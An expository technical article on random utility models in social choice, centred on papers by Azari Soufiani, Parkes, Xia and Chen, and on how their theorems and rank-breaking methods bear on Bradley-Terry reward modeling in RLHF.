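# Lirong Xia's random utility models for social choice and their bearing on RLHF reward modeling

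## Voting as estimation, and the model it shares with RLHF

A random utility model is a statistical description of how people rank things. Each alternative, such as a candidate in an election, has a hidden score, and each person perceives those scores with some random error and ranks the alternatives accordingly. Psychologists and economists have used such models since the 1920s. In 2012 Hossein Azari Soufiani, David Parkes and Lirong Xia, all then at Harvard, applied them to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. They published a second paper, with William Chen, in 2013. They use the ballots in an election to estimate the hidden scores, then rank the alternatives by those estimates to get the group's ranking.

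Developers of language models use the same mathematics in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a language model's responses, and a separate network called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The usual formula for fitting the reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, is a random utility model with two alternatives and a particular kind of noise. This raises the question of how much of the work on voting applies to reward models.

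According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Xia was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from 2011 to 2013, hosted by Parkes, and then spent eleven years at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. He has been a professor of computer science at Rutgers University since September 2024.

### Votes as noisy reports of a true ranking

Voting as estimation goes back to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. He supposed that the alternatives have a true order of merit, which voters see imperfectly. In his model, as Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia describe it in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012), for every pair of alternatives, a voter's preference agrees with the true order with the same probability $p > 1/2$. The group should choose the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable, which is called the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

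Finding that ranking takes one line of algebra. Suppose the ballots contain $M$ pairwise judgments in all, and some proposed ranking disagrees with $d$ of them. If the proposed ranking were the true one, the ballots would have probability

$$p^{M-d}(1-p)^{d} = p^{M}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}.$$

The fraction in brackets is below 1, so each disagreement lowers the probability, and the best ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements. Kemeny's rule, a twentieth-century voting method, chooses this ranking, and later work recognized it as the maximum likelihood answer to Condorcet's problem. The value of $p$ doesn't affect which ranking wins.

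Azari Soufiani and colleagues find two faults in the model. First, it does not account for strength of preference. The same $p$ applies to every pair, so a voter is as likely to confuse the best alternative with the worst as to confuse two near-equals. Second, it allows an individual voter to hold cyclic preferences, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, because each pair gets its own independent draw.

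The cycles are not rare. If the true order is A, B, C, a voter's preferences form a cycle when the voter gets only the A–C pair wrong, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$, or only that pair right, which has probability $p(1-p)^2$. The sum is $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.7, this is 0.21, so about a fifth of the model's probability goes to opinions that no ranked ballot can express. (In the Condorcet paradox, by contrast, every voter is consistent and the majorities cycle.) Discarding the cyclic draws gives the Mallows model, but this keeps the single $p$ and so still doesn't capture strength of preference.

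Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute. Azari Soufiani and colleagues note that finding its winner is complete for a complexity class that contains NP, so no known algorithm is fast on every large election.

### Scores plus noise

The random utility model (RUM) removes both faults by putting numbers underneath the ranking. Each alternative $j$ has a true score $\theta_j$. A voter draws a noisy utility for each alternative,

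$$X_j = \theta_j + \text{noise},$$

with a fresh and independent noise term each time, and ranks the alternatives from the highest $X_j$ to the lowest. The probability of a ranking is the probability that the $X$'s fall in that order. Cycles cannot occur, since real numbers do not cycle. Strength of preference comes in through the gaps: when two scores lie far apart, noise seldom reverses them, and when they lie close together it often does.

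Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged. The scores' absolute level therefore can't be determined from the data, and whoever fits the model has to fix one score, typically at zero.

The shape of the noise is the modeler's choice. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who proposed the model in 1927, used the normal distribution. That is a natural assumption, but it turns the probability of a ranking into a nested integral for which Azari Soufiani and colleagues knew of no analytical solution. Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, makes the integral collapse. Write $\lambda_j = e^{\theta_j}$ and call it the weight of alternative $j$. Under Gumbel noise, $X_j$ falls below a value $x$ with probability $\exp(-\lambda_j e^{-x})$. The chance that all of $j$'s rivals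 fall below $x$ is a product of such terms, and in a product of exponentials the weights simply add. Averaging over the possible values of $X_j$ leaves

$$\Pr(j \text{ comes first}) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Gumbel noise has a further convenient property: learning which alternative came first does not disturb the relative chances of the others. So a voter's ranking behaves like a series of draws. Pick the top alternative with probability proportional to its weight, remove it, pick the next from those that remain, and so on. For a ranking that places alternative $\pi(1)$ first, $\pi(2)$ second and so on down to $\pi(m)$, this gives

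$$\Pr(\pi) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\lambda_{\pi(j)}}{\lambda_{\pi(j)} + \lambda_{\pi(j+1)} + \cdots + \lambda_{\pi(m)}},$$

which is the Plackett-Luce model. With only two alternatives, $a$ and $b$, a single factor survives:

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 when the scores are equal.

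For example, suppose alternatives A, B and C have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A comes first with probability 0.6, and B then beats C with probability 0.3/0.4, so the ranking ABC has probability 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. The probability that A beats B is the sum over the rankings that place A higher, which are ABC (0.45), ACB (0.15) and CAB (about 0.067). The total is 2/3, or 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3). C's weight does not affect this result because whether $X_A$ exceeds $X_B$ does not depend on $X_C$.

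In terms of scores, A's lead over B is $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.3 = \ln 2$, about 0.69. The logistic function of $\ln 2$ is $1/(1 + 1/2)$, which again gives A a 2/3 probability of beating B. B beats C with probability 3/4, and A beats C with probability 6/7. Condorcet's model would use the same probability for all three pairs.

Plackett-Luce was already popular by 2012 because its formula is easy to work with, but it assumes Gumbel noise. Azari Soufiani and colleagues wanted to allow other noise distributions, and most of their paper is about how to fit the scores in those cases.

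### From ballots to a reward model

RLHF replaces the candidates with responses. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, and marks the better one. The reward model $r$ takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write the standard assumption about the annotators as

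$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = F\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $F$ is an increasing function whose form depends on the noise. Gumbel noise makes $F$ the logistic function and gives Bradley-Terry. Another kind of noise would give another $F$, and with it a different training objective.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which is Condorcet's criterion again. In practice developers minimize the negative logarithm of that probability. For a dataset in which annotators preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

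$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

Suppose the network currently gives response A a reward $\ln 2$ higher than response B. If the annotator chose A, the comparison adds $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, to the loss. If the annotator chose B, it adds $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The surprising choice, B, also pushes the two rewards together twice as hard as the expected choice, A, pushes them apart. If annotators prefer A two times in three, the pushes cancel on average and the gap stays at $\ln 2$.

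The language model then trains against the finished reward model. In the classical formulation that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained policy $\pi$ (the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The penalty is $1/\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without limits on what the network can represent, the best policy is

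$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

This step has no counterpart in an election, and it makes the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. A voting rule uses only the order, so doubling every $\theta_j$ leaves the winner unchanged. In RLHF, the reward gap of $\ln 2$ between A and B multiplies the odds of producing A over B by $2^\beta$, which is 2 when $\beta$ is 1 and 32 when $\beta$ is 5. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during policy training.

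As with utilities in the voting model, only differences between rewards matter. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt does not change the loss. It does not change the best policy either, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Bradley-Terry training therefore does not by itself determine whether a good answer to one prompt should get a higher reward than a good answer to another.

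### A few free scores against one network

Both fields use the same formula but apply it to quite different objects. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare the two settings in general terms, and most of their contrasts apply to the 2012 model.

| | Random utility model for voting | Reward model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | a short, fixed list | all possible prompts with their responses |
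| Scores | one free number for each alternative | the output of one network for every alternative |
| Typical data | each voter's ranking of the whole list | each annotator's choices on a few pairs |
| Result | a ranking of the list | a reward for any response, including new ones |

The row on scores matters most. With five candidates, the voting model has five scores to estimate, or four if one is fixed at zero. Only the ballots connect one candidate's score to another's, and a candidate who enters after the vote has no score. Most of the responses a reward model will have to score don't exist yet when the annotators do their work, so it has to infer a new response's score from features the response shares with old ones.

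*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes each response by a list of features $\mathbf{x}$ and defines its reward as a weighted sum $\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x} \rangle$, with the same weights $\mathbf{w}$ for every response. A real reward model fits this description if one treats the network's internal representation of the text as the features and holds it fixed. Because the weights are shared, the rewards can't be set independently. Raising the reward of one response means changing $\mathbf{w}$, which also changes the reward of every other response with overlapping features, so some rankings of the responses are impossible whatever the annotators prefer.

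A theorem about recovering a few free scores from enough ballots therefore does not automatically apply to a reward model, even one whose noise distribution is exactly right. It applies at most to the artificial case in which every response has its own adjustable reward and annotators have compared all the responses often enough. How the network generalizes beyond that case is a separate question. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on this question and neglected how the reward combines the views of people who disagree.

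The noise also means something different in the two settings. Condorcet assumes that all voters are trying to identify the same truth, so their disagreements are errors. Ge and colleagues accept that assumption for estimation problems but doubt that it suits AI alignment, where annotators may disagree because they hold different values.

### Who draws the connection

Later authors drew the link between the two literatures. Ge and colleagues write that RLHF generally derives its reward function from maximum likelihood estimation of a random utility model, and Halpern and colleagues describe the standard pipeline in the same terms. The two lines of work seem to share an origin in Thurstone's 1927 model, rather than RLHF having grown out of the Harvard papers. For the model itself, Halpern and colleagues cite Thurstone, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden, among others,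 and their long bibliography includes neither the 2012 paper nor the 2013 one. Dai and Fleisig come a little closer to Xia when they cite work on mixtures, which model a population as several groups with different scores, including two papers he co-wrote, in 2016 and 2018.

Xia himself seems to have published nothing on reward modeling. The paper lists on his home page and in his CV, which run to 2024, include many titles on Plackett-Luce and random utility models but none about RLHF. Two papers from 2026 deal with language models. In *Shortlisting*, Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) study how to cut a large pool of alternatives down to a list that voters can manage. They mention RLHF in passing as an existing example, since the language model produces a few of its many possible outputs and human workers give preferences over those. The paper does not discuss how to fit a reward to these preferences.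 In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), including Xia, ask which language models to combine when another model will merge their responses into one. They test their methods on multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. Like Condorcet's problem, this involves pooling fallible sources to find the truth, but it uses no human preferences or reward model.

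## Fitting the scores under other kinds of noise: the 2012 paper

Under normal noise, unlike Gumbel noise, the probability of a ranking is a nested integral. Write $f$ for the density of the noise. The probability that a voter ranks A first, B second and C third is

$$\Pr(ABC)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\int_{x_C}^{\infty}\int_{x_B}^{\infty} f(x_A-\theta_A)\,f(x_B-\theta_B)\,f(x_C-\theta_C)\;dx_A\,dx_B\,dx_C .$$

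The probability of a ballot ranking A over B over C is an integral over the candidates' utilities, where C's can take any value, B's must exceed C's, and A's must exceed B's. Each extra candidate adds a layer to the integral, so a complete ballot on 15 candidates needs 15 layers. Searching directly for the best-fitting scores means recomputing the integral for every ballot each time the scores change. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that for many kinds of noise, any local optimum in this search is also a global one, and they give an algorithm that finds the best scores without computing the integral.

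### Conditions for a well-behaved search

The scores are chosen to maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum over voters of the logarithm of each ballot's probability. A numerical search for the maximum can get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. Theorem 1 rules this out when the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. The log-likelihood is then a concave function of the scores, so any peak is the highest. Normal noise qualifies, since the logarithm of its density is a downward parabola, and so does Gumbel noise. The noise may differ between alternatives, such as normal noise with different variances, provided that the modeler fixes those variances in advance.

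The proof treats a ranking as a list of inequalities. If a voter ranks $a$ directly above $b$, then $(\theta_a+\zeta_a)-(\theta_b+\zeta_b)\ge 0$, where $\zeta$ is the noise. Each inequality is linear in the scores and noise together, so the combinations of scores and noise that produce a given ranking form a convex set. If two combinations produce the ranking ABC, for example, so does the one halfway between them. A log-concave density restricted to a convex set is still log-concave, and by a theorem of András Prékopa, integrating out some of its variables leaves a log-concave function of the others. Integrating out the noise gives the probability of the ranking, so the logarithm of that probability is concave in the scores. The log-likelihood of all the votes is the sum of these logarithms, so it is concave too.

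The paper's introduction lists normal, Gumbel, Laplace and Cauchy noise as covered by its results, but including Cauchy noise is a mistake for Theorem 1. The Cauchy density, proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$, is a bell curve with very heavy tails, and its logarithm curves upward wherever $|x|>1$. The theorem's formal corollary names only normal and Gumbel noise.

Concavity does not guarantee that the peak lies at finite scores. If one alternative comes first on every ballot, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. By Theorem 2, with one score fixed at zero, the set of best scores is bounded if and only if, however the alternatives are split into two groups, each group has a member that beats a member of the other on at least one ballot. Lester Ford proved this for Plackett-Luce in 1957, and the 2012 paper extends it to other noise. Each recorded win of $a$ over $b$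 limits how far $b$'s score can exceed $a$'s, because too wide a gap would make that ballot nearly impossible. The condition guarantees a chain of recorded wins from any alternative to any other, so these limits add up to a limit on every gap. The argument does not use log-concavity, so it also holds for Cauchy noise.

Several sets of scores may still tie for the best fit. According to Theorem 3, they all give the same ranking as long as none contains two equal scores. If two best-fitting sets ranked a pair of alternatives in opposite orders, some weighted average of the two sets would give that pair equal scores, and by concavity it would fit just as well.

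### Simulating the hidden utilities

If the voters' utilities were visible, fitting would be easy. With normal noise of fixed variance, the best estimate of a candidate's score is the average of the utilities that voters drew for that candidate. But ballots show only the order of the utilities. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard method for data with hidden parts, therefore alternates between computing the expected utilities, given the ballots and the current scores, and averaging them over the voters to get new scores.

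Azari Soufiani and colleagues knew of no formula for the expected utilities, so they estimate them by simulation, a method called Monte Carlo EM. For each voter, the program keeps a list of utilities in the order of the ballot. It picks a position at random and redraws the utility there from the noise distribution around the current score, truncated so that the new value stays between its neighbors. Suppose a ballot reads ABC and the current utilities are 2.0, 1.1 and −0.3. To redraw B's utility, the program samples from a bell curve centered on $\theta_B$ and cut off below −0.3 and above 2.0. Repeating this many times, which is called Gibbs sampling, yields utilities with the right distribution for that ballot, and the program averages them.

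In an example with two candidates, A and B, the noise has variance 1, two-thirds of the voters prefer A, and both scores start at zero. A voter who prefers A then has an expected utility of 0.56 for A and −0.56 for B, and a voter who prefers B has the reverse. Averaging over all voters gives A a score of 0.19 and B a score of −0.19, a gap of 0.38. The gap widens to 0.52 and 0.57 in the next two rounds and settles at 0.61, where the model predicts that A wins two times in three.

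### Simulated voters, an election and sushi

The first experiments used simulated voters with known true scores, normal noise, and 5 or 10 alternatives. Three rounds of EM with 4,000 samples usually recovered the order. Accuracy rose with the number of voters, but more slowly when the noise was larger.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues then took 280 votes on 15 candidates from a collection of real elections. The true ranking is unknown, so they fitted a ranking to all 280 votes and tested how well smaller samples reproduced it. This shows only whether the method is consistent with itself. With half of the votes, the average Kendall correlation (the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree) was a little above 0.4. That is modest, since a correlation of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs.

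The most informative experiment compared normal noise with Plackett-Luce. The researchers used data from the election and from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked 10 kinds of sushi, but they fitted the models to random samples of only 10 to 50 rankings. The normal model also had a free variance for each alternative. Extra parameters help a model fit its training data, so the fairest test is the predictive log-likelihood, which the researchers computed on 100 random votes not used in the fitting.

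| Normal model's advantage in predictive log-likelihood (standard deviation) | 10 rankings | 50 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | −56.1 (89.5) | 40.1 (5.1) |
| Election | 91.3 (103.8) | 87.4 (30.5) |

Both differences are significant with 50 rankings, but neither is with 10. An advantage of 40.1 over 100 votes means the normal model gave a typical unseen sushi ranking about 1.5 times the probability that Plackett-Luce did. For the election, the factor is about 2.4.

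Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, measure fit to the training data and penalize extra parameters. With 50 rankings, the normal model was significantly better on AIC but not on BIC, which has a larger penalty. The published AIC figures seem to subtract one point per extra parameter instead of the usual two. With the usual penalty, the normal model's AIC advantage on the sushi data falls from 35.2 to 25.2, which is twice its standard deviation and so barely significant.

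The better-fitting model has no guarantee against false peaks, as the paper acknowledges, because it fits the variances and Theorem 1 assumes that they are fixed. The method was also slow, taking 13.3 seconds per voter for 100 rounds of EM on an ordinary PC of the time, or about an hour for the 280 votes.

### Which guarantees survive in a reward model

RLHF seldom needs the 2012 paper's algorithm. When an annotator compares two responses, only the difference between their utilities matters, so the nested integral reduces to a single standard function. If annotators ranked longer lists, the integral would return for noise other than Gumbel, and the faster method in the 2013 paper with Chen is for Plackett-Luce, which is the Gumbel case. The 2012 paper's theorems matter more for RLHF because they describe the function that any fitting method has to maximize.

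If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the log-likelihood is also concave in the weights, because a linear change of variables keeps a concave function concave. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013), a paper on choosing which voters to question, extended both theorems to scores that are linear in the attributes of voters and alternatives. Its version of Theorem 2 also requires that different weights give different scores.

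Developers usually train the whole network, however, and then the guarantee fails. Suppose a toy network computes the reward as $abx$, where $x$ is a feature of the response and $a$ and $b$ are trainable weights. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same rewards as setting both to −1. Halfway between, both weights are zero and every response gets the same reward. If annotators favor responses with a high $x$, the fit is worse at this midpoint than when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but a concave function can't be lower between two equally high points.

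The condition in Theorem 2 fails almost everywhere in RLHF data. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. The winner of that comparison has never lost, so if each response had its own free reward, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards would be infinite. Sharing weights across prompts helps, because raising this winner's reward may worsen the fit on other comparisons. But if some setting of the final layer's weights ranks every training comparison correctly, doubling those weights always improves the fit, and a large network may well reach such a setting.

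Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a regularization penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores, which keeps the rewards finite and gives a unique solution. When data are scarce, the penalty largely determines the answer. With two responses and one recorded outcome, $\lambda=0.1$ gives a reward gap of 2.1 (a win probability of 89%), and $\lambda=0.01$ gives a gap of 3.9 (98%).

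Chains of comparisons also determine which rewards one can meaningfully compare. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, argues that a reward model's scores are comparable only between items, or features, connected by similar training comparisons.

### How little pairwise labels reveal about the noise

With normal noise of variance 1, A beats B with probability $\Phi\big((\theta_A-\theta_B)/\sqrt2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probit curve is almost the same as the logistic curve of Bradley-Terry after rescaling. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) puts the ratio of the scales at about 1.7, and with that adjustment the curves never differ by more than 0.01. A developer who switched from one to the other would get nearly the same rewards in different units, and could cancel the change by adjusting $\beta$, the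 parameter that sets how strongly the language model responds to reward.

Comparisons between only two responses can't show whether the noise is logistic or normal, because either distribution can match any win rate. With three responses, the predictions differ slightly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90.0% of the time under logistic noise and 91.1% under normal noise. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

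The tails differ more. At a gap where an upset has a 1-in-1,000 chance under normal noise, it has about a 1-in-190 chance under the rescaled logistic. This affects how strongly a mislabeled comparison, where the annotator picked a response with a much lower reward, pulls on the rewards. As the gap widens, that pull levels off under the logistic loss but keeps growing under the probit loss. Under Cauchy noise it shrinks toward zero, which makes the fit robust to bad labels but also makes the log-likelihood non-concave.

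A reward model that assumes the wrong noise distribution can still rank responses correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Bradley-Terry training orders alternatives by their average utility whenever the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative. Their result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a score that can be set freely for each alternative. The requirement that the noise distribution be the same for every alternative is the most likely to fail.

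### What Plackett-Luce assumes

Plackett-Luce does not strictly require Gumbel noise. A ranking depends only on the order of the utilities, so stretching the utility scale unevenly turns Gumbel noise into some other distribution without changing any ranking. Under Gumbel noise, the probability that the utility of alternative $j$ falls below $x$ is $G(x)^{\lambda_j}$, where $\lambda_j$ is the alternative's weight and $G(x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$ is the same for every alternative. Stretching the scale changes $G$ but not the exponents. An alternative with weight 2 therefore behaves like the better of two draws from a common distribution, and one with weight 1 like a single draw. Each of the three draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the first alternative wins two times in three.

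*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) connects this assumption to survival analysis. Medical statisticians use the Cox proportional hazards model to study survival times. The model assigns each patient a hazard, which is the momentary risk of dying, given that the patient is still alive. It assumes that the ratio of any two patients' hazards stays constant over time. The probability that a given patient dies next is that patient's hazard divided by the sum of the hazards of all patients still alive. This is the Plackett-Luce formula, with "dies next" in place of "takes the next place in the ranking."

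Proportional hazards imply that a response with a greater weight than its rival is more likely to clear any bar. This fails when a divisive response is compared with a bland one. The divisive response is more likely to clear a high bar, because some people love it, but less likely to clear a low bar, because others hate it. Nagpal expects reward models to misestimate preferences in such cases, but he offers only an argument and an illustration, not an experiment.

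### Letting the noise differ between responses

Normal noise with unequal variances can describe a divisive response. If the utilities of $i$ and $j$ have means $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, their difference is also normal, with mean $\theta_i-\theta_j$ and variance $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2$. The probability that it is positive is

$$\Pr(i \succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

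In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C, each 75% of the time. If the noise has the same standard deviation for all three, A beats C 91.1% of the time. If B's noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the others have 1, this rises to 98.4%. Changing one variance therefore moves the figure by about seven points, compared with about one point for changing the shape of the noise. The sushi and election experiments changed the shape and freed the variances together, so we can't tell from them which change improved the fit, but the variances look more important for pairwise data.

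Siththaranjan and colleagues use this formula to train a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above. They interpret the variance as the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that influences the annotator but that the model cannot observe. They tested the model on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and withheld those labels from the model. The model detected the conflict between the two criteria, since the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

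They also measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The mean-and-variance model did so 30.5% of the time when they scored responses by the mean. Scoring by a pessimistic value near the bottom of each response's distribution cut this to 20.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. A variant that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of utility levels reached 13.4% with the same kind of pessimistic scoring.

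Learning the variance creates a new ambiguity. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. In their experiments, the plain mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley-Terry. After training on one dataset, for example, it picked the better response in 78.7% of pairs in a standard benchmark, compared with 79.4% for Bradley-Terry.

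Their remedy is to label single responses as well as pairs, recording whether each response's score exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its score must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. With these labels, accuracy on the same benchmark rose to between 79.9% and 83.8%. The labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, so some of the gain may reflect what those models had already learned.

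Other recent work changes different assumptions about the noise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let the scale of the noise depend on the annotator, and allow a negative scale for someone who tends to pick the worse response. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a neural network to learn the distribution of each reward instead of fixing its shape.

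Khorasani and colleagues let the noise scale vary by prompt in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the reward gap divided by the prompt's noise scale, $q$. Choices alone determine only this ratio, so a gap of 2 with $q=2$ looks the same as a gap of 1 with $q=1$. To estimate $q$, they also use annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the winner, but they don't claim to recover the true noise. Their best version beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, with a reward model as judge. That version also adjusts for preference strength and response length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the noise scale.

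Bradley-Terry sets $q$ to 1 for every prompt. On prompts where annotators' judgments are noisier, the fitted reward gap is therefore smaller, and the language model learns less from them even if the real difference in quality is just as large.

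## Breaking rankings into pairs: the 2013 paper and how RLHF uses rankings

The 2012 algorithm was slow. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani and the same colleagues, joined by William Chen, returned to the Plackett-Luce model to find a faster way to fit it. Their method breaks every ranking into pairwise comparisons and then solves one set of linear equations. Developers of reward models also break rankings into pairs, and the paper includes a test of which pairs they can safely keep.

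### Solving for the weights

The method of moments is an alternative to maximum likelihood. It sets the averages that the model predicts equal to the averages in the data and solves for the parameters. Each equation is called a moment condition. When the equations can't all hold at once, the generalized method of moments chooses the parameters that come closest to satisfying them.

Write $\gamma_i$ for the weight of alternative $i$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. Under Plackett-Luce, $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$, so

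$$\Pr(i \succ j)\,\gamma_j = \Pr(j \succ i)\,\gamma_i ,$$

because both sides equal $\gamma_i\gamma_j/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. If we put observed shares in place of the probabilities, the equations for different pairs will usually contradict each other. Azari Soufiani and colleagues therefore add up the equations that involve each alternative. They first choose a breaking, which is a rule for which pairs of positions in a ranking to compare. If $s_{ij}$ is the share of rankings in which the breaking records a win for $i$ over $j$, the condition for alternative $i$ is

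$$\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}\,\gamma_j = \gamma_i \sum_{j\neq i} s_{ji}.$$

In matrix form this is $P\gamma = 0$, where each off-diagonal entry $P_{ij}$ is $s_{ij}$ and each diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is the negative of $i$'s total losses. These equations always have a solution, so the method needs no iteration.

The paper's example has two rankings, $1 \succ 2 \succ 3$ and $2 \succ 3 \succ 1$. Full breaking compares every pair of positions. Doubling every entry of $P$ clears the fractions without changing the solution, and gives

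$$2P=\begin{pmatrix}-2 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 2\\ 1 & 0 & -3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row requires $\gamma_1 = 3\gamma_3$, and the first row then gives $\gamma_2 = 5\gamma_3$, so the weights are $(3, 5, 1)/9$, or about (0.33, 0.56, 0.11). Adjacent breaking compares only neighboring positions, so it ignores the win of 1 over 3 in the first ranking and of 2 over 1 in the second. Its solution is $(2, 2, 1)/5$, which ties 1 and 2 for first place. The maximum likelihood estimate is about (0.22, 0.61, 0.17). Such disagreement is unsurprising with only two rankings. The important question is whether the estimates approach the true weights as rankings accumulate.

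The solution also describes a random walk. From each alternative, the walker moves only to alternatives that beat it, and more often to those that beat it more often. An alternative's weight is the long-run share of time the walker spends there. Rank Centrality, an algorithm that Sahand Negahban and colleagues published in 2012 for pairwise data, computes these shares, and the 2013 paper shows that it is a method-of-moments estimator for Bradley-Terry. With full breaking, the solution is unique and gives every alternative a positive weight if and only if the walker can get from any alternative to any other. This is Ford's chain-of-wins condition, so full breaking has a unique answer exactly when maximum likelihood does.

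### Which pairs pass the test

Theorem 3 of the 2013 paper gives the condition for a breaking to be consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the true weights if the rankings follow Plackett-Luce. For every two alternatives $i$ and $j$, the odds that $i$ is above $j$ in the rankings where the breaking compares them must equal $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$.

Consider again the alternatives A, B and C with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true odds of A over B are 2.

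| Positions compared | Recorded odds of A over B | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| every pair (full breaking) | 2 | yes |
| first against each lower place | 2 | yes |
| last two places | 2 | yes |
| first against second | 1.75 | no |
| each place against the next (adjacent breaking) | 1.78 | no |
| last against each higher place | 2.84 | no |
| first against last | 3.5 | no |

The consistent breakings follow the order in which Plackett-Luce builds a ranking. If A and B are both still available when the voter fills place $k$, and the voter picks one of them, the odds that it is A are $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$, whatever else is available. Comparing place $k$ with all lower places, which the paper calls position-$k$ breaking, is therefore consistent, and so is any combination of such breakings. Top-$k$ breaking combines the first $k$ position breakings, bottom-$k$ breaking compares all pairs among the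 last $k$ places, and full breaking compares all pairs in the ranking.

When comparing A and B, adjacent breaking ignores the rankings in which C comes between them. ACB has probability 0.15 and BCA has probability 0.043, so the ignored rankings favor A by 3.5 to 1, and the remaining rankings understate A's advantage over B. By Theorem 5, adjacent breaking is consistent only if all the weights are equal. In this example, its estimates converge to about (0.55, 0.32, 0.13).

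Keeping only the comparison of first against last makes the opposite mistake, because it uses only the discarded rankings. The figure of 3.5 is derived from Theorem 3, and the 2013 paper does not discuss this breaking. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia proved in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (2014) that using first against last alone is inconsistent for a wide class of random utility models.

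### Speed, accuracy and the reviewers' doubts

The usual way to fit Plackett-Luce in 2013 was the minorize-maximize (MM) algorithm, which increases the likelihood at each step. For $n$ rankings of $m$ alternatives, each step takes time proportional to $m^3n$. Full breaking takes time proportional to $m^2n$ to count the pairs and $m^{2.376}$ to solve the equations, and does each only once. Top-$k$ breaking with a small $k$ is faster still, since the counting time grows only in proportion to $m$, but it uses less of each ranking. In the experiments, its estimates became more accurate but took longer to compute as $k$ rose.

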